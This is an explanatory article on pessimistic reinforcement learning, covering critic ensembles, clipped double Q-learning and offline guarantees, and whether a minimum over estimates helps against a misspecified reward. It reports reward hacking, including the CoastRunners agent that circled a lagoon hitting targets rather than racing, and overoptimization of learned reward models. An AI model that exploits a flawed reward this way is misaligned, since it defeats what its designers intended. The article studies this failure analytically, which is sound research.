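# Value estimation error and reward misspecification in pessimistic reinforcement learning

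## Errors in the value estimate and errors in the reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In many methods, the agent estimates how much reward each option will bring in the long run and prefers the options with high estimates. If an estimate is wrong, the agent may expect reward that never arrives. The agent may also collect exactly the reward it expected and still fail at the task its designers intended, because the reward itself was wrong. A common remedy for bad estimates is to train several estimators and use the lowest estimate. This is a form of *pessimism*, which means acting on a deliberately low estimate where the agent is uncertain. The remedy works well enough to raise the question of whether it would also help against a bad reward.

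### States, rewards and values

At each time step, the agent observes a *state* s, the situation it is in, and chooses an *action* a. Its *policy*, usually written π, is the rule it uses to choose actions. The environment responds with a *reward* r, a single number, and a next state s′. The agent aims for a high *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ. The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of what it would count for now.

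The *value function* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. It obeys the *Bellman equation*:

Q(s, a) = r + γ E[Q(s′, a′)], where a′ is the policy's action in s′ and E is the average over possible outcomes.

In words, a move is worth the reward it brings now plus the discounted worth of the position it leads to.

Q is too large to tabulate for tasks of realistic size, so a neural network called the *critic* estimates it. In actor-critic methods, a second network, the actor, represents the policy, and training shifts the policy towards actions with high estimated Q. The critic learns from stored transitions, each a record of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. For each transition, training moves Q(s, a) towards the target y = r + γQ(s′, a′).

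The target includes the critic's own estimate of the next state's value, a method called *bootstrapping*. This lets the agent learn before an episode ends, but an error at s′ passes back to s, and from there to the states before it. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) shows how these errors accumulate. If each update leaves a small residual δ, the critic estimates the discounted sum of r − δ over all future steps instead of the discounted sum of r. The resulting gap between the critic's estimate and the true expected return is the *value estimation error*. The true return is measured under the reward the agent trains on, whether or not that reward is well specified.

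### Why the maximum of fair guesses is too high

Noise in the critic would matter less if it averaged out. It doesn't, because the agent picks the action with the highest estimate.

Suppose two actions are each worth 3.5, but the agent doesn't know this and estimates the value of each by rolling a die. Each estimate is unbiased, since a die averages 3.5. The agent then takes the action with the higher roll and treats that roll as the action's value. The higher of two dice averages 161/36, or about 4.47. With three actions, the average highest roll is 4.96, and with six it is 5.56. The excess over 3.5 comes entirely from selecting the highest roll.

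Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this effect in Q-learning, whose target takes the maximum over all actions in the next state. They modelled the estimation error as independent noise, spread evenly between −ε and ε. With n equally good actions, the maximum then exceeds the true value by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, before discounting. That is a third of ε for two actions and two thirds for five. Equally good actions are the worst case, and the bias disappears if the best action is far enough ahead that its error range does not overlap with the runner-up's. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more trouble in navigation, where many movements lead to about equally good places, than in games, where few moves are good.

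Bootstrapping can turn a small bias into an error large enough to prevent learning. Under worst-case assumptions, an agent with five actions and a goal 60 steps away is expected to fail to learn the best route unless ε stays below about 0.0094, when reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. In a simulated robot task, one of the weaker approximators often produced values 10 or more above the correct ones, although the largest final reward was 1.

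Hwang and Hong (2025), in *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods*, derive the effect from Jensen's inequality, a general fact about averages, so it does not depend on dice or on evenly spread noise. When estimates are right on average, the largest of their averages is never more than the average of the largest estimate: max E[Q] ≤ E[max Q]. The agent computes the right-hand side when it needs the left.

Actor-critic methods take no explicit maximum, but they update the actor to favor actions the critic rates highly, which has a similar effect. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that a small enough update of the actor also produces overestimation, provided the critic's estimates are not already too low on average. They also found that a critic's estimates were clearly higher than the returns its policy earned in two simulated locomotion tasks.

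### The smaller of two estimates

One remedy is to use one estimate to select the action and a second to value it. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) introduced this double estimator. In the dice game, the first two dice are used to select the action and a fresh die is used to value it. The fresh die averages 3.5 again because it played no part in the selection. When the actions differ in value, the method can give a slightly low estimate, because the first estimate sometimes leads to an inferior action being selected.

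All this requires the second estimate to be independent of the first. Fujimoto and colleagues observe that two critics in an actor-critic method are "not entirely independent", since they learn from the same stored transitions and from each other's estimates. In some states the second critic will come out even higher than the first, which is itself usually too high. Their fix was to cap one with the other. The result is *clipped double Q-learning*, with the target

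y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)).

Their lower-compute implementation trains both critics towards this one y. In the dice game, the agent would now compare the winning roll with the fresh die and use the lower number as its estimate. That estimate averages 651/216, or about 3.01, so an overestimate of nearly 1 becomes an underestimate of about a half.

Fujimoto and colleagues argue that underestimation is preferable to overestimation because the policy avoids actions with low estimates, so an underestimate tends not to spread the way an overestimate does. They also note that the expected minimum of several noisy estimates falls as the noise grows. The target therefore favours states where the estimates are reliable, which makes the method pessimistic. But underestimation causes problems of its own. In *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021) constructed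 a two-state problem in which the starting state is worth 110 under the best policy. Double Q-learning can settle on that value, but it can also get stuck near 100 or 101, where noise hides which action is better. The clipped version can also get stuck in a slightly modified problem.

The idea extends to any number of critics. A *critic ensemble* is a set of value networks that start from different random weights and learn the same task. *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes optimizing behaviour over the ensemble's minimum value estimate as a common strategy against overestimation. Hwang and Hong list several later algorithms that adopted the two-critic target.

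In the clipped target, the reward r is outside the minimum, so both critics receive the same reward, even if it is wrong, and the minimum applies only to their estimates of future value. In Ren and colleagues' model of the learning process, each critic's new estimate is a common target, R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], plus its own noise term, where V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. The critics differ only in the noise. The reward is part of the common target, so taking the minimum leaves any error in the reward unchanged.

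### When the reward itself is wrong

So far we have assumed that the reward is correct. In practice, a program usually cannot compute the *true reward* R, which expresses what the designer wants, so the agent trains on a *proxy reward* R_p, a measurable quantity that the designer hopes is an adequate substitute.

In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, most people would say the goal is to finish quickly, ideally ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company's researchers trained on the score, which they had assumed would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them as they reappeared.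 Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

A critic that predicted a high score for circling in the lagoon would have been right, so this failure does not require an error in the value estimate. The score was a poor measure of how well the agent raced, and a more accurate critic would only have led the agent to the lagoon sooner.

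*Reward misspecification* is a lasting difference between the proxy reward and the true reward, and more data labelled with the same proxy does not remove it. This makes it different from reward noise that averages to zero, which cancels out over repeated visits. In the lagoon, the agent received the proxy reward every time, so repeated visits did not correct the error.

It is also hard to avoid by careful design. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy *unhackable* if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. They show that this condition essentially never holds over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, unless one of the two rewards is constant or both rank all policies alike. So for nearly any useful proxy, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the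 true return. The theorem leaves open whether training will find such a change, as it did in CoastRunners.

### From several critics to several proxies

The two failures do look alike. In both, an optimizer searches for high numbers and so gravitates to places where the numbers are too high. This suggests an argument by analogy:

*A minimum over several imperfect critics keeps an agent away from actions that one of them overrates. So a minimum over several imperfect proxies should keep it from exploiting the faults of any one proxy.*

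A reader of the critic literature might infer this general claim, but it shouldn't be attributed to any particular author. The closest published argument concerns language models, which developers often tune by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a network called a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains on the reward model's scores. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) score each answer by the lowest of three such predictions. They defend this choice partly by citing results from offline reinforcement learning (learning from a fixed set of recorded data), including a paper on ensembles of critics. But their proxy rewards are learned, and the argument may not apply to a handwritten score like the one in CoastRunners.

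The proposal to combine several reward functions is older than the clipped target. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) lists it among possible defences against reward hacking, for instance by averaging the functions or taking their minimum. The paper adds that some bad behaviours may affect all the reward functions "in a correlated manner". In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert make a related case for giving an agent many objectives, such as human autonomy, fairness and predictability, so that each guards against excessive pursuit of the others.

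Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) state in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that taking the minimum over several reward models works only if at least one of them does not overestimate the true reward. In the boat race, a second proxy that measured progress around the course would rate the lagoon low, so the minimum would be low too. A second proxy that counted the same targets with different weights would help little.

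The analogy depends on two distinctions. The first is whether an error is in the critic or in the reward. The second is whether the error is *member-specific*, meaning it differs between ensemble members and so shows up as disagreement, or *shared*, meaning all members are wrong in the same direction on the same input. All four combinations occur. If critic errors were always member-specific and reward errors always shared, the analogy would fail.

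| | Member-specific error | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| **Critic** | Different random starting weights lead two critics to different values for the same action | Two critics learn from the same transitions and overrate the same unfamiliar action |
| **Reward** | Two reward models, trained on the same comparisons from different random seeds, disagree about an unusual answer | Two versions of the boat-race score both pay for circling in the lagoon |

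The inference might hold only in the lower left cell. A learned reward is itself an estimate from finite data, so it has statistical error, much as a critic does. Coste and colleagues report that larger training sets reduce *overoptimization*, in which the proxy keeps rising while the true reward stalls and then falls. This suggests that not all of the reward model's error comes from the labels. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on the design of reward models, likewise says that reward models are easier to exploit when they have too few parameters or too little training data, and separately warns that a single model can inherit systematic biases. More labels of the same kind reduce the statistical error but not the systematic error, and only the latter is misspecification in the sense used above. The CoastRunners score has no statistical error because nobody estimated it from data.

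The members of an ensemble share even some of their statistical error. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the members train on identical data and differ only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. If the data happen to contain few comparisons involving some kind of answer, every member has little evidence about it, and their scores for such answers may or may not differ.

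## What a minimum over critics removes and what it leaves

Expected return is a sum of rewards, so an error in the reward adds a separate sum to it. A critic's output can therefore be written as the value the designer cares about plus the reward error plus the estimation error. Taking the minimum over critics affects only the estimation error.

### Splitting a critic into three terms

Fix a policy π and let the agent train on the proxy reward R_p. As Fujimoto and colleagues showed, a critic estimates the discounted sum of r − δ, where δ is the residual error that each update leaves behind. Here r is the proxy reward, so for critic i

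Q_i(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ(R_p − δ_i)].

The sum runs over all future steps t, and E averages over the states and actions that follow when the agent takes a in s and then keeps to π. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the right-hand side splits into E[Σ γᵗR_p], which is the true expected return under the proxy, and −E[Σ γᵗδ_i], which is the critic's estimation error. Call the second part e_i. Writing the proxy as R + (R_p − R) splits the first part again:

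Q_i = Q_R + M + e_i, where M = E[Σ γᵗ(R_p − R)].

Q_R is the expected return under the true reward. M is the reward misspecification, added up over the future in the same way as the reward itself. It has no index i, because every critic trains on the same proxy. Adding one number to every entry in a list raises the lowest entry by that number, so

min Q_i = Q_R + M + min e_i.

M passes through the minimum unchanged.

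Clipped double Q-learning applies the minimum at every update, which might seem to give it more of a hold on M. It doesn't. Suppose each critic fits the clipped target up to a small fitting error ε_i:

Q_i(s, a) = R_p(s, a) + γE[min Q_j(s′, a′)] + ε_i(s, a).

Substituting the three terms for each Q cancels both rewards and leaves e_i(s, a) = γE[min e_j(s′, a′)] + ε_i(s, a). The pessimism builds up from step to step, but only in the estimation error e_i. M satisfies its own Bellman equation, M(s, a) = R_p(s, a) − R(s, a) + γE[M(s′, a′)], which contains no minimum over critics. The fitting error ε_i may well depend on the proxy, since a jagged reward can be harder for a network to fit than a smooth one. That would change e_i but not M.

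M can be large even when the proxy is only slightly wrong at each step. If the proxy reward is 0.1 too high at every step of some loop and γ is 0.99, staying in the loop forever gives M = 10. But a large M is not always harmful. If the proxy reward were 0.1 too high everywhere, in a task that never ends, M would be 10 for every action and the ranking of actions would not change. Misspecification reverses the choice between two actions only if M is larger for the worse action by more than the difference in their true values.

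How much does the minimum subtract? If the estimation errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the smaller of two averages about −0.56σ and the smallest of ten about −1.54σ. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, use an approximation for any number N of critics:

E[min Q_i] ≈ m − Φ⁻¹((N − π/8)/(N − π/4 + 1)) σ,

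where m is the average estimate, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and π is, for once, the number 3.14. The formula gives 0.60σ for two critics and 1.56σ for ten, close to the exact values. For one robot dataset An and colleagues needed as many as 500 critics for stable learning, and there the formula gives about 3.03σ. Going from ten critics to 500 thus only about doubles the penalty.

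With two critics there is an exact identity that needs no assumption about the distribution. Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, point out that

min(Q₁, Q₂) = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − |Q₁ − Q₂|/2.

The minimum of the two critics is their average minus a penalty equal to half their disagreement, |Q₁ − Q₂|/2. M is present in both critics, so it cancels in the difference and does not change the penalty, but it remains in full in the average.

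### A better estimate and a worse choice

Suppose an agent has three actions, A, B and C, with true values 10, 9 and 2. Under the proxy, A and B have their true values but C has a value of 11, so M is 9 for C and zero for the others. Two critics have the errors shown here.

| Action | True value | Error of critic 1 | Error of critic 2 | Critic 1, true reward | Minimum, true reward | Critic 1, proxy | Minimum, proxy |
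|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −1 | +0.5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 9 | +3 | −1 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 11 |

Under the true reward, an agent that relies on critic 1 alone takes B, because critic 1 overrates B by 3. An agent that uses the minimum avoids this error and takes A, the best action.

Under the proxy, the agent using critic 1 alone still takes B, which is truly worth 9, while the agent using the minimum takes C, which is truly worth 2. Critic 1's overestimate of B happened to keep the agent from exploiting the proxy by taking C, and the minimum removed that overestimate. Critics with no errors would value the three actions at 10, 9 and 11, so an agent using them would also take C. The minimum therefore led the agent to the same bad choice that perfect estimation of the proxy would produce.

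These numbers were chosen to show that better estimation can worsen the outcome, not that it usually does. The result would reverse if the two critics had errors of +3 and −3 for C. Critic 1's estimate for C would be 14, and the agent relying on it would take C. The minimum for C would be 8, so the agent using the minimum would take A. The minimum prevents the exploit here, but only because the critics disagree about C.

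The example also assumes that the agent chooses the action with the highest minimum over the critics. An and colleagues train the actor this way. Fujimoto and colleagues train the actor on critic 1 alone, so the minimum affects its choice only indirectly, through critic 1's training targets.

### Errors that the critics share

The figures of 0.56σ and 1.54σ assumed independent errors, which is generous. Split each estimation error into a part c that all critics share and a part u_i specific to one critic. Then

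min Q_i = Q_R + M + c + min u_i,

and the shared estimation error passes through the minimum just as M does. The difference between the two lies in the cure. More transitions can reduce c but not M.

Critics can end up with a large c in at least two ways. An and colleagues describe the first, which concerns actions close to the recorded ones. If all critics agree on the value of a recorded action, each estimate near that action changes roughly in a straight line, with a slope given by the critic's gradient (the direction and rate of steepest increase). When all the gradients point nearly the same way, the estimates rise or fall together in some direction. An action a short way along that direction lies outside the data, and the critics may all overrate it by a similar amount. An and colleagues prove that if the gradients have length 1 and the cosine similarity between the least similar pair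 is 1 − ε, then at distance k in the direction where the critics vary least, the variance between them is at most k²ε(N − 1)/(Nd), where d is the number of action dimensions. The penalty therefore goes to zero as ε does.

An and colleagues therefore add a term to the training objective that pushes the critics' gradients apart, which cut the required number of critics to as little as a tenth. The term makes the critics disagree more about unfamiliar actions, so taking the minimum lowers the value estimates for those actions further, but it does not give the critics different information about the reward.

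The other way is through the training target. Many algorithms train every critic towards the same pessimistic target, and Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) argue in *Why So Pessimistic?* that this can undermine the pessimism. They analysed very wide networks and used the ensemble's mean minus one standard deviation as the pessimistic estimate, in place of the minimum. If each critic has its own target, bootstrapping propagates each critic's errors separately, and the standard deviation is taken only at the end. Subtracting it is always a penalty, because a standard deviation cannot be negative. If the critics share a target, the algorithm subtracts a standard deviation at each step, and bootstrapping then combines these amounts using weights that depend on how similarly the network treats different inputs. Some of these weights can be negative, so the intended penalty may become a bonus.

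To check whether this also happens outside infinitely wide networks, Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 small simulations with linear critics. In 221 of them, at least one state-action pair received a bonus. They also compared the targets on recorded data from a simulated ant-like robot in a maze. Agents trained with shared targets, including the shared minimum, failed completely at the harder mazes with either 4 or 64 critics. Agents trained with separate targets did well, although the code differed by only two lines. Sharing is not always so damaging. An and colleagues used a shared minimum and got better results on two locomotion datasets by adding critics. All of these scores use the training reward, so they reflect the estimation error and do not measure M.

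### How much a group of correlated judges is worth

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, preprint, August 2026) gives the most explicit treatment of partly shared errors, but for a neighbouring problem. It studies groups of judges, which are reward models or other language models acting as graders, that score a language model's answers. Unlike the critics in an ensemble, each judge has its own standard for a good answer, so the misspecification can differ between members. In the notation above, M becomes M_i, and a minimum can act on whatever part of M_i is not common to all the judges.

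Afrin and Shihab write judge j's score for an answer as the answer's true quality, plus an offset that is constant for the prompt, plus an error e_j that depends on the answer. Assume that all J judges have errors with variance σ² and that the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The error of the mean score then has variance

Var(ē) = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With ρ = 0 this is σ²/J, the usual reward for averaging. With ρ = 1 it is σ², and the extra judges contribute nothing. The same fact can be put as an *effective ensemble size*, the number of independent judges whose mean would be equally noisy:

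J_eff = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ).

Disagreement, meaning the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean, has the expected value

E[D] = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J,

provided that the judges have the same offset for the prompt. Without that condition, a judge who is simply stricter than the others adds to the disagreement on every answer.

For five judges whose errors each have variance σ² and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance of the mean error is (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5)σ² = 0.6σ². The effective size is therefore 5/3, or about 1.67 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation helps very little, since the effective size can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. The expected disagreement, measured as the variance among the judges, is 0.4σ². The two variances add up to σ² because any error that remains in the mean doesn't appear as disagreement.

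Disagreement within a group of judges is a poor guide to how wrong the group is. If judge j has error c + u_j, where c is shared by all J judges and the u_j are independent of c and of each other, the group's mean has variance Var(c) + Var(u)/J. The expected disagreement is Var(u)(J − 1)/J, which does not depend on c. Judges that all reward long answers can therefore agree closely and be badly wrong. The mean can also be fairly accurate despite wide disagreement when the judges' independent errors are large.

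These formulas describe the mean of the judges' scores. The split into shared and member-specific error also holds for a minimum, because the minimum of c + u_j is c plus the minimum of the u_j, so the shared error c remains. Correlation weakens a minimum too, but the effective size doesn't measure by how much, because it describes the noise in a mean. For normal errors with standard deviation σ, the lowest of five independent scores is on average 1.16σ below the truth. At a correlation of 0.5, only the member-specific part, with standard deviation √0.5 σ, contributes to this gap, which shrinks to 0.82σ. Three independent judges would give about the same gap (0.85σ), although the effective size here is only 1.67.

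### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, the size of the judges' shared error cannot be determined from their scores. Let h be any function of the answers that averages to zero, and imagine a second world in which the true quality of each answer is higher by h and every judge's error is lower by h. These changes cancel, so each judge gives each answer the same score in both worlds, and the disagreement between judges is also the same. No calculation that uses only the scores can distinguish the two worlds, even though their shared errors differ by h.

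The argument covers every function of the scores, including the minimum and the mean, and it also applies to critics. In the three-action example, both critics estimate the value of C at 11. They would give the same estimate if the proxy were correct and C were truly worth 11. The agent cannot distinguish these two cases using only its critics' outputs, however many critics it has. A penalty computed from those outputs alone therefore cannot specifically penalize misspecification, because it would discourage C equally whether C was an exploit or a good action.

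The proof leaves open the possibility of solving the problem with extra information. Afrin and Shihab name two kinds, an external measure of quality and structural assumptions about the errors. An external measure could be a program that checks whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct, but the measure may itself be noisy. If its noise has variance τ² and is independent of the judges' errors, comparing the judges against it adds the same apparent error to each judge and raises the estimated variance of the mean's error by τ². The disagreement between judges does not change. If two measures with independent noise are available, one can correct for this by computing each judge's error against both measures and taking the covariance between the two sets of errors, in which the noise cancels. In a simulation with known errors, the corrected estimate stayed within 0.002 of the true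 value of 0.625. Independence is difficult to achieve in practice, since two measures built from similar language models may well share their mistakes.

### Exploits in rarely visited states

Pessimism about value estimates can still keep an agent away from a bad reward if the exploit lies in states the agent has rarely visited. The critics have little data there and are likely to disagree, so the minimum lowers the exploit's estimated value, as it does for everything else unfamiliar.

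The premise has experimental support. An and colleagues trained ten critics on recorded data from a simulated running robot and measured the penalty, which is the gap between the ensemble's mean and its minimum. Throughout training, the penalty was much larger for random actions than for actions drawn from the policy that had collected the data, and the difference widened as they added critics.

In the three-action example, C scores 1 higher than A under the proxy. Suppose the critics are accurate about A and B but have independent normal errors about C. With two critics, the minimum places C below A on average if the errors' standard deviation is above about 1.8. With ten critics, a standard deviation of 0.65 is enough. So a large ensemble can suppress a small exploit even when its critics disagree fairly mildly.

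Whether this protection lasts depends on where the data come from. This is inferred from the decomposition, not from experiments. When an agent learns online, each visit to C adds a transition that carries the proxy reward. As all the critics fit these transitions, their member-specific errors shrink and so does the penalty, while M stays at 9. Suppose the standard deviation starts at 10 and falls inversely with the square root of the number of visits, as it would for an average of independent samples. The expected penalty then drops below 1 after 32 visits with two critics and after 237 with ten. Neural networks won't follow this rule exactly, but some decline in the penalty seems hard to avoid. Extra critics delay the exploit, but once C looks best, the agent visits it more often, which removes the remaining disagreement faster.

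Ciosek and colleagues describe *pessimistic underexploration*, in which an agent that maximizes a low estimate of value avoids actions it knows little about. Its policy can narrow around a false peak in the estimate, and then it does not collect the data that would correct the mistake. If the agent's reward is a bad proxy, underexploration could keep it from finding an exploit for a long time. It would also keep the agent from finding good unfamiliar actions, which is why researchers treat it as a defect.

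The usual remedies for underexploration would also weaken the accidental protection. Fujimoto and colleagues add random noise to the agent's actions, which will sometimes take it into unfamiliar states nearby. Ciosek and colleagues let the agent explore according to a high estimate, the critics' mean plus a multiple of their disagreement, while still training on the low one. Their agent scored about 5,033 on a simulated humanoid task, against 4,586 for a standard method, which is a good reason to adopt the change when the reward is right. But if the critics disagree about an exploit, this rule makes the agent more likely to try it. *Improving Actor-Critic Training with Steerable Action-Value Approximation Errors* (2024) also treats underexploration as a problem, and lets the designer set the degree of pessimism separately for the actor and the critic.

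An offline agent, by contrast, has a fixed dataset and cannot visit C to find out more. Both An and colleagues and Ghasemipour and colleagues note that it cannot correct its errors through further interaction. If the dataset has few or no examples of the exploit, the critics' disagreement about it, and therefore the penalty, may persist to the end of training. This requires that the critics disagree in the first place, which similar gradients can prevent, and that the penalty does not turn into a bonus. If whoever collected the data had already found the lagoon in the boat race, the dataset would contain many laps around it, the critics would agree on its high score, and taking the minimum would lower that score very little.

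## What proofs about pessimism assume about the reward

Theorists have proved guarantees for pessimism in the offline setting. These guarantees are about the agent's performance under a particular reward, so how useful they are to a designer depends on whether that reward is the true one.

### A guarantee for a fixed dataset

In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) study an agent that learns from K recorded episodes of H steps each. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to maximize their undiscounted sum. The main danger in their analysis is a *spurious correlation*, the selection effect from the dice game, which arises because the agent uses the same data to estimate values and to choose between them.

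Suppose a single-step task has one action worth 0.5, with 100 noisy records in the dataset, and twenty actions worth 0, with one record each. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the good action's average is typically off by about 0.1, while the highest of the twenty single records is 1.87 on average. An agent that picks the action with the highest average will almost always choose a worthless one. If the agent first subtracts 3/√n from the average of each action with n records, the good action scores about 0.2 and the highest of the others about −1.1, so the agent usually chooses correctly.

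Jin and colleagues' algorithm, *pessimistic value iteration* or PEVI, extends this correction to many steps. It works backwards from the last step of the episode. At step h it does the following:

1. For each state and action, estimate from the data the reward now plus the value of the next state, which it has already computed.
2. Subtract a penalty Γ_h(s, a).
3. Cut the result to the range from 0 to H − h + 1, the most that the remaining steps can pay.
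4. Choose the action with the highest result, and use that result as the value of s when moving back to step h − 1.

The penalty has to be an *uncertainty quantifier*. This means that with probability at least 1 − ξ, where ξ is a small number the designer picks, Γ_h is at least as large as the error of the estimate in line 1, for all states, actions and steps at once. Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π, π* for the best policy and π̂ for the learned one. Whenever the penalty does cover the errors,

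J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 Σ_h E_π*[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)].

The left-hand side is the *regret*, the return that the agent loses by not following the best policy. On the right, E_π* averages over the states and actions that the best policy visits. The bound holds because the penalty ensures that no estimate is too high, so the learned policy is worth at least its estimated value. The estimate for the best policy can be too low by at most 2Γ_h at each step, with Γ_h from the estimation error and Γ_h from the penalty. Since the agent maximizes these estimates, its regret cannot exceed the total underestimate for the best policy.

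So the dataset needs to cover only the best policy well. In the simplest case, where each state and action has its own feature, the penalty is β/√(N + 1), where β is a constant and N is the number of records of that action in that state. More generally, Jin and colleagues consider tasks whose rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. If the data cover the best policy well enough, the regret is at most of order d^(3/2)H²/√K, apart from a logarithmic factor, where H is the number of steps in an episode and K is the number of episodes. With a hundred times as many episodes, this bound is roughly ten times smaller.

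Unlike PEVI's penalty, a minimum over critics is not guaranteed to subtract at least as much as the error. The critics may share the error, or the intended penalty may become a bonus, as Ghasemipour and colleagues showed. PEVI is therefore close to the best case for pessimism about values.

The proof places one condition on the data, which Jin and colleagues call *compliance*. The recorded rewards and next states must come from the same environment in which the regret is measured. The data collector may have chosen actions in any way, even adversarially, and need not have explored well. Because the condition is so mild, Jin and colleagues call the guarantee "assumption-free", in quotation marks. They had statistical error in mind. *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which builds on PEVI, describes the penalty as a way to reduce "potential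 bias due to finite data".

When the reward is misspecified, the compliance assumption determines which reward defines J in the theorem. If the records contain the proxy reward R_p, they comply with an environment whose reward is R_p. The theorem then bounds regret under R_p but gives no bound on regret under the true reward R.

### Splitting the regret

To see what the guarantee is worth under the true reward, write J_R and J_p for the expected return under R and R_p. Let M(π) be the expected sum of R_p − R over an episode in which the agent follows π. This is the misspecification term from the decomposition of the critic, now counted from the start of an episode. Then J_p(π) = J_R(π) + M(π). If π* is the best policy under the true reward, it follows that

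J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂) = [J_p(π*) − J_p(π̂)] + [M(π̂) − M(π*)].

The first bracket compares π* with the learned policy under the proxy. Jin and colleagues' argument works with any comparison policy, not only the one that is optimal under the proxy, so this bracket is at most twice the sum of the penalties along π*. It shrinks towards zero or below as the data grow. The second bracket is the amount by which the proxy overstates the value of the learned policy, minus the amount by which it overstates the value of π*. It contains no estimate, so more data can affect it only by changing which policy the agent learns.

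That change may be for the worse. In the earlier example, actions A and C are truly worth 10 and 2, but the proxy values them at 10 and 11. Suppose that 1 percent of the records are of C and the rest are of A, and that the penalty for an action with n records is 10/√n. Ignoring sampling noise, the agent takes A as long as the dataset has fewer than about 8,100 records. Above that, C's proxy value minus its penalty is higher than A's, so the agent takes C and the true regret jumps from 0 to 8. The first bracket is then −1 and the second is 9.

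If the proxy R_p differs from R by at most ε at each step, the second bracket is at most 2Hε. For 100 steps and ε = 0.01, this bound is 2 out of a possible 100. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) rejects this assumption because all the paper's examples violate it, including the boat race.

A proxy reward can also lead to a bad policy when its error is small relative to the largest reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a task in which reaching the goal gives a large reward but then leaves the agent in an ordinary state for a very long time. Another state is useful only as a way to the goal. If the proxy reward for each step in that state is one twentieth of the goal's reward, the policy that maximizes average proxy reward stays there and never reaches the goal.

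### Pessimism about a learned reward

PEVI takes the recorded reward as fact. A reward model is an estimate, so an agent can be pessimistic about the reward as well. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work out what this achieves when people compare answers to a prompt. They assume that the reward is linear,

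r(s, a) = θᵀφ(s, a),

where φ(s, a) is a known list of d features of the prompt s and the answer a, and θ is an unknown list of weights. They also assume that people choose according to the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the probability of preferring answer a₁ to a₀ is

exp(r₁)/(exp(r₀) + exp(r₁)).

An answer whose reward is higher by 1 therefore wins 73 percent of the time.

The usual method finds the weights θ̂ that make the recorded choices most probable, and picks the answers that score highest under θ̂. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible answers in which this method loses at least 0.1 of expected reward, however many comparisons it has. Their alternative uses a *confidence set* of all weights within a certain distance of θ̂. The distance between two lists of weights is large if they differ on answers that people often compared, and small if they differ only on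 rarely compared ones. The radius of the set shrinks roughly as √(d/n) for n comparisons. The agent scores each policy by the lowest expected reward that any weights in the set assign to it, and picks the policy with the highest score. In the four-answer problem, this method's regret falls as 1/√n.

The proof resembles the one for PEVI. If the true weights are in the set, no policy scores above its true expected reward. The chosen policy scores at least as high as the best policy, whose score falls short of its true expected reward by at most twice a penalty. This penalty is small if the data cover the best policy well. The chosen policy is therefore worse than the best one by at most twice that penalty.

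This method takes a minimum over reward functions, so it can account for errors in the reward, which a minimum over critics cannot. But it needs *realizability*, the assumption that the true function is in the set the method considers. Here, this means that the features φ must be rich enough for some weights to reproduce the true reward exactly, and that people's choices must follow the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the true reward.

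If the second condition fails, more data can make matters worse. Suppose that raters treat length as worth an extra 0.5 of reward, although it adds no value. They then prefer the longer of two equally good answers 62 percent of the time. As comparisons accumulate, the estimated bonus for length settles at 0.5 and the confidence set shrinks around that value. Under the usual formula for a 95 percent interval, a bonus of zero falls outside the interval after about 66 such comparisons. Until then, the set still contains the true reward, and the minimum gives the longer answer no credit for its length. Afterwards, every reward in the set includes a bonus for length, so the minimum does too.

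### The worst case over several proxies

Nothing in the logic of the floor requires the rewards in the set to come from one estimate. Take any collection of proxies R₁, …, R_k and score each policy by its lowest expected return,

W(π) = minᵢ Jᵢ(π).

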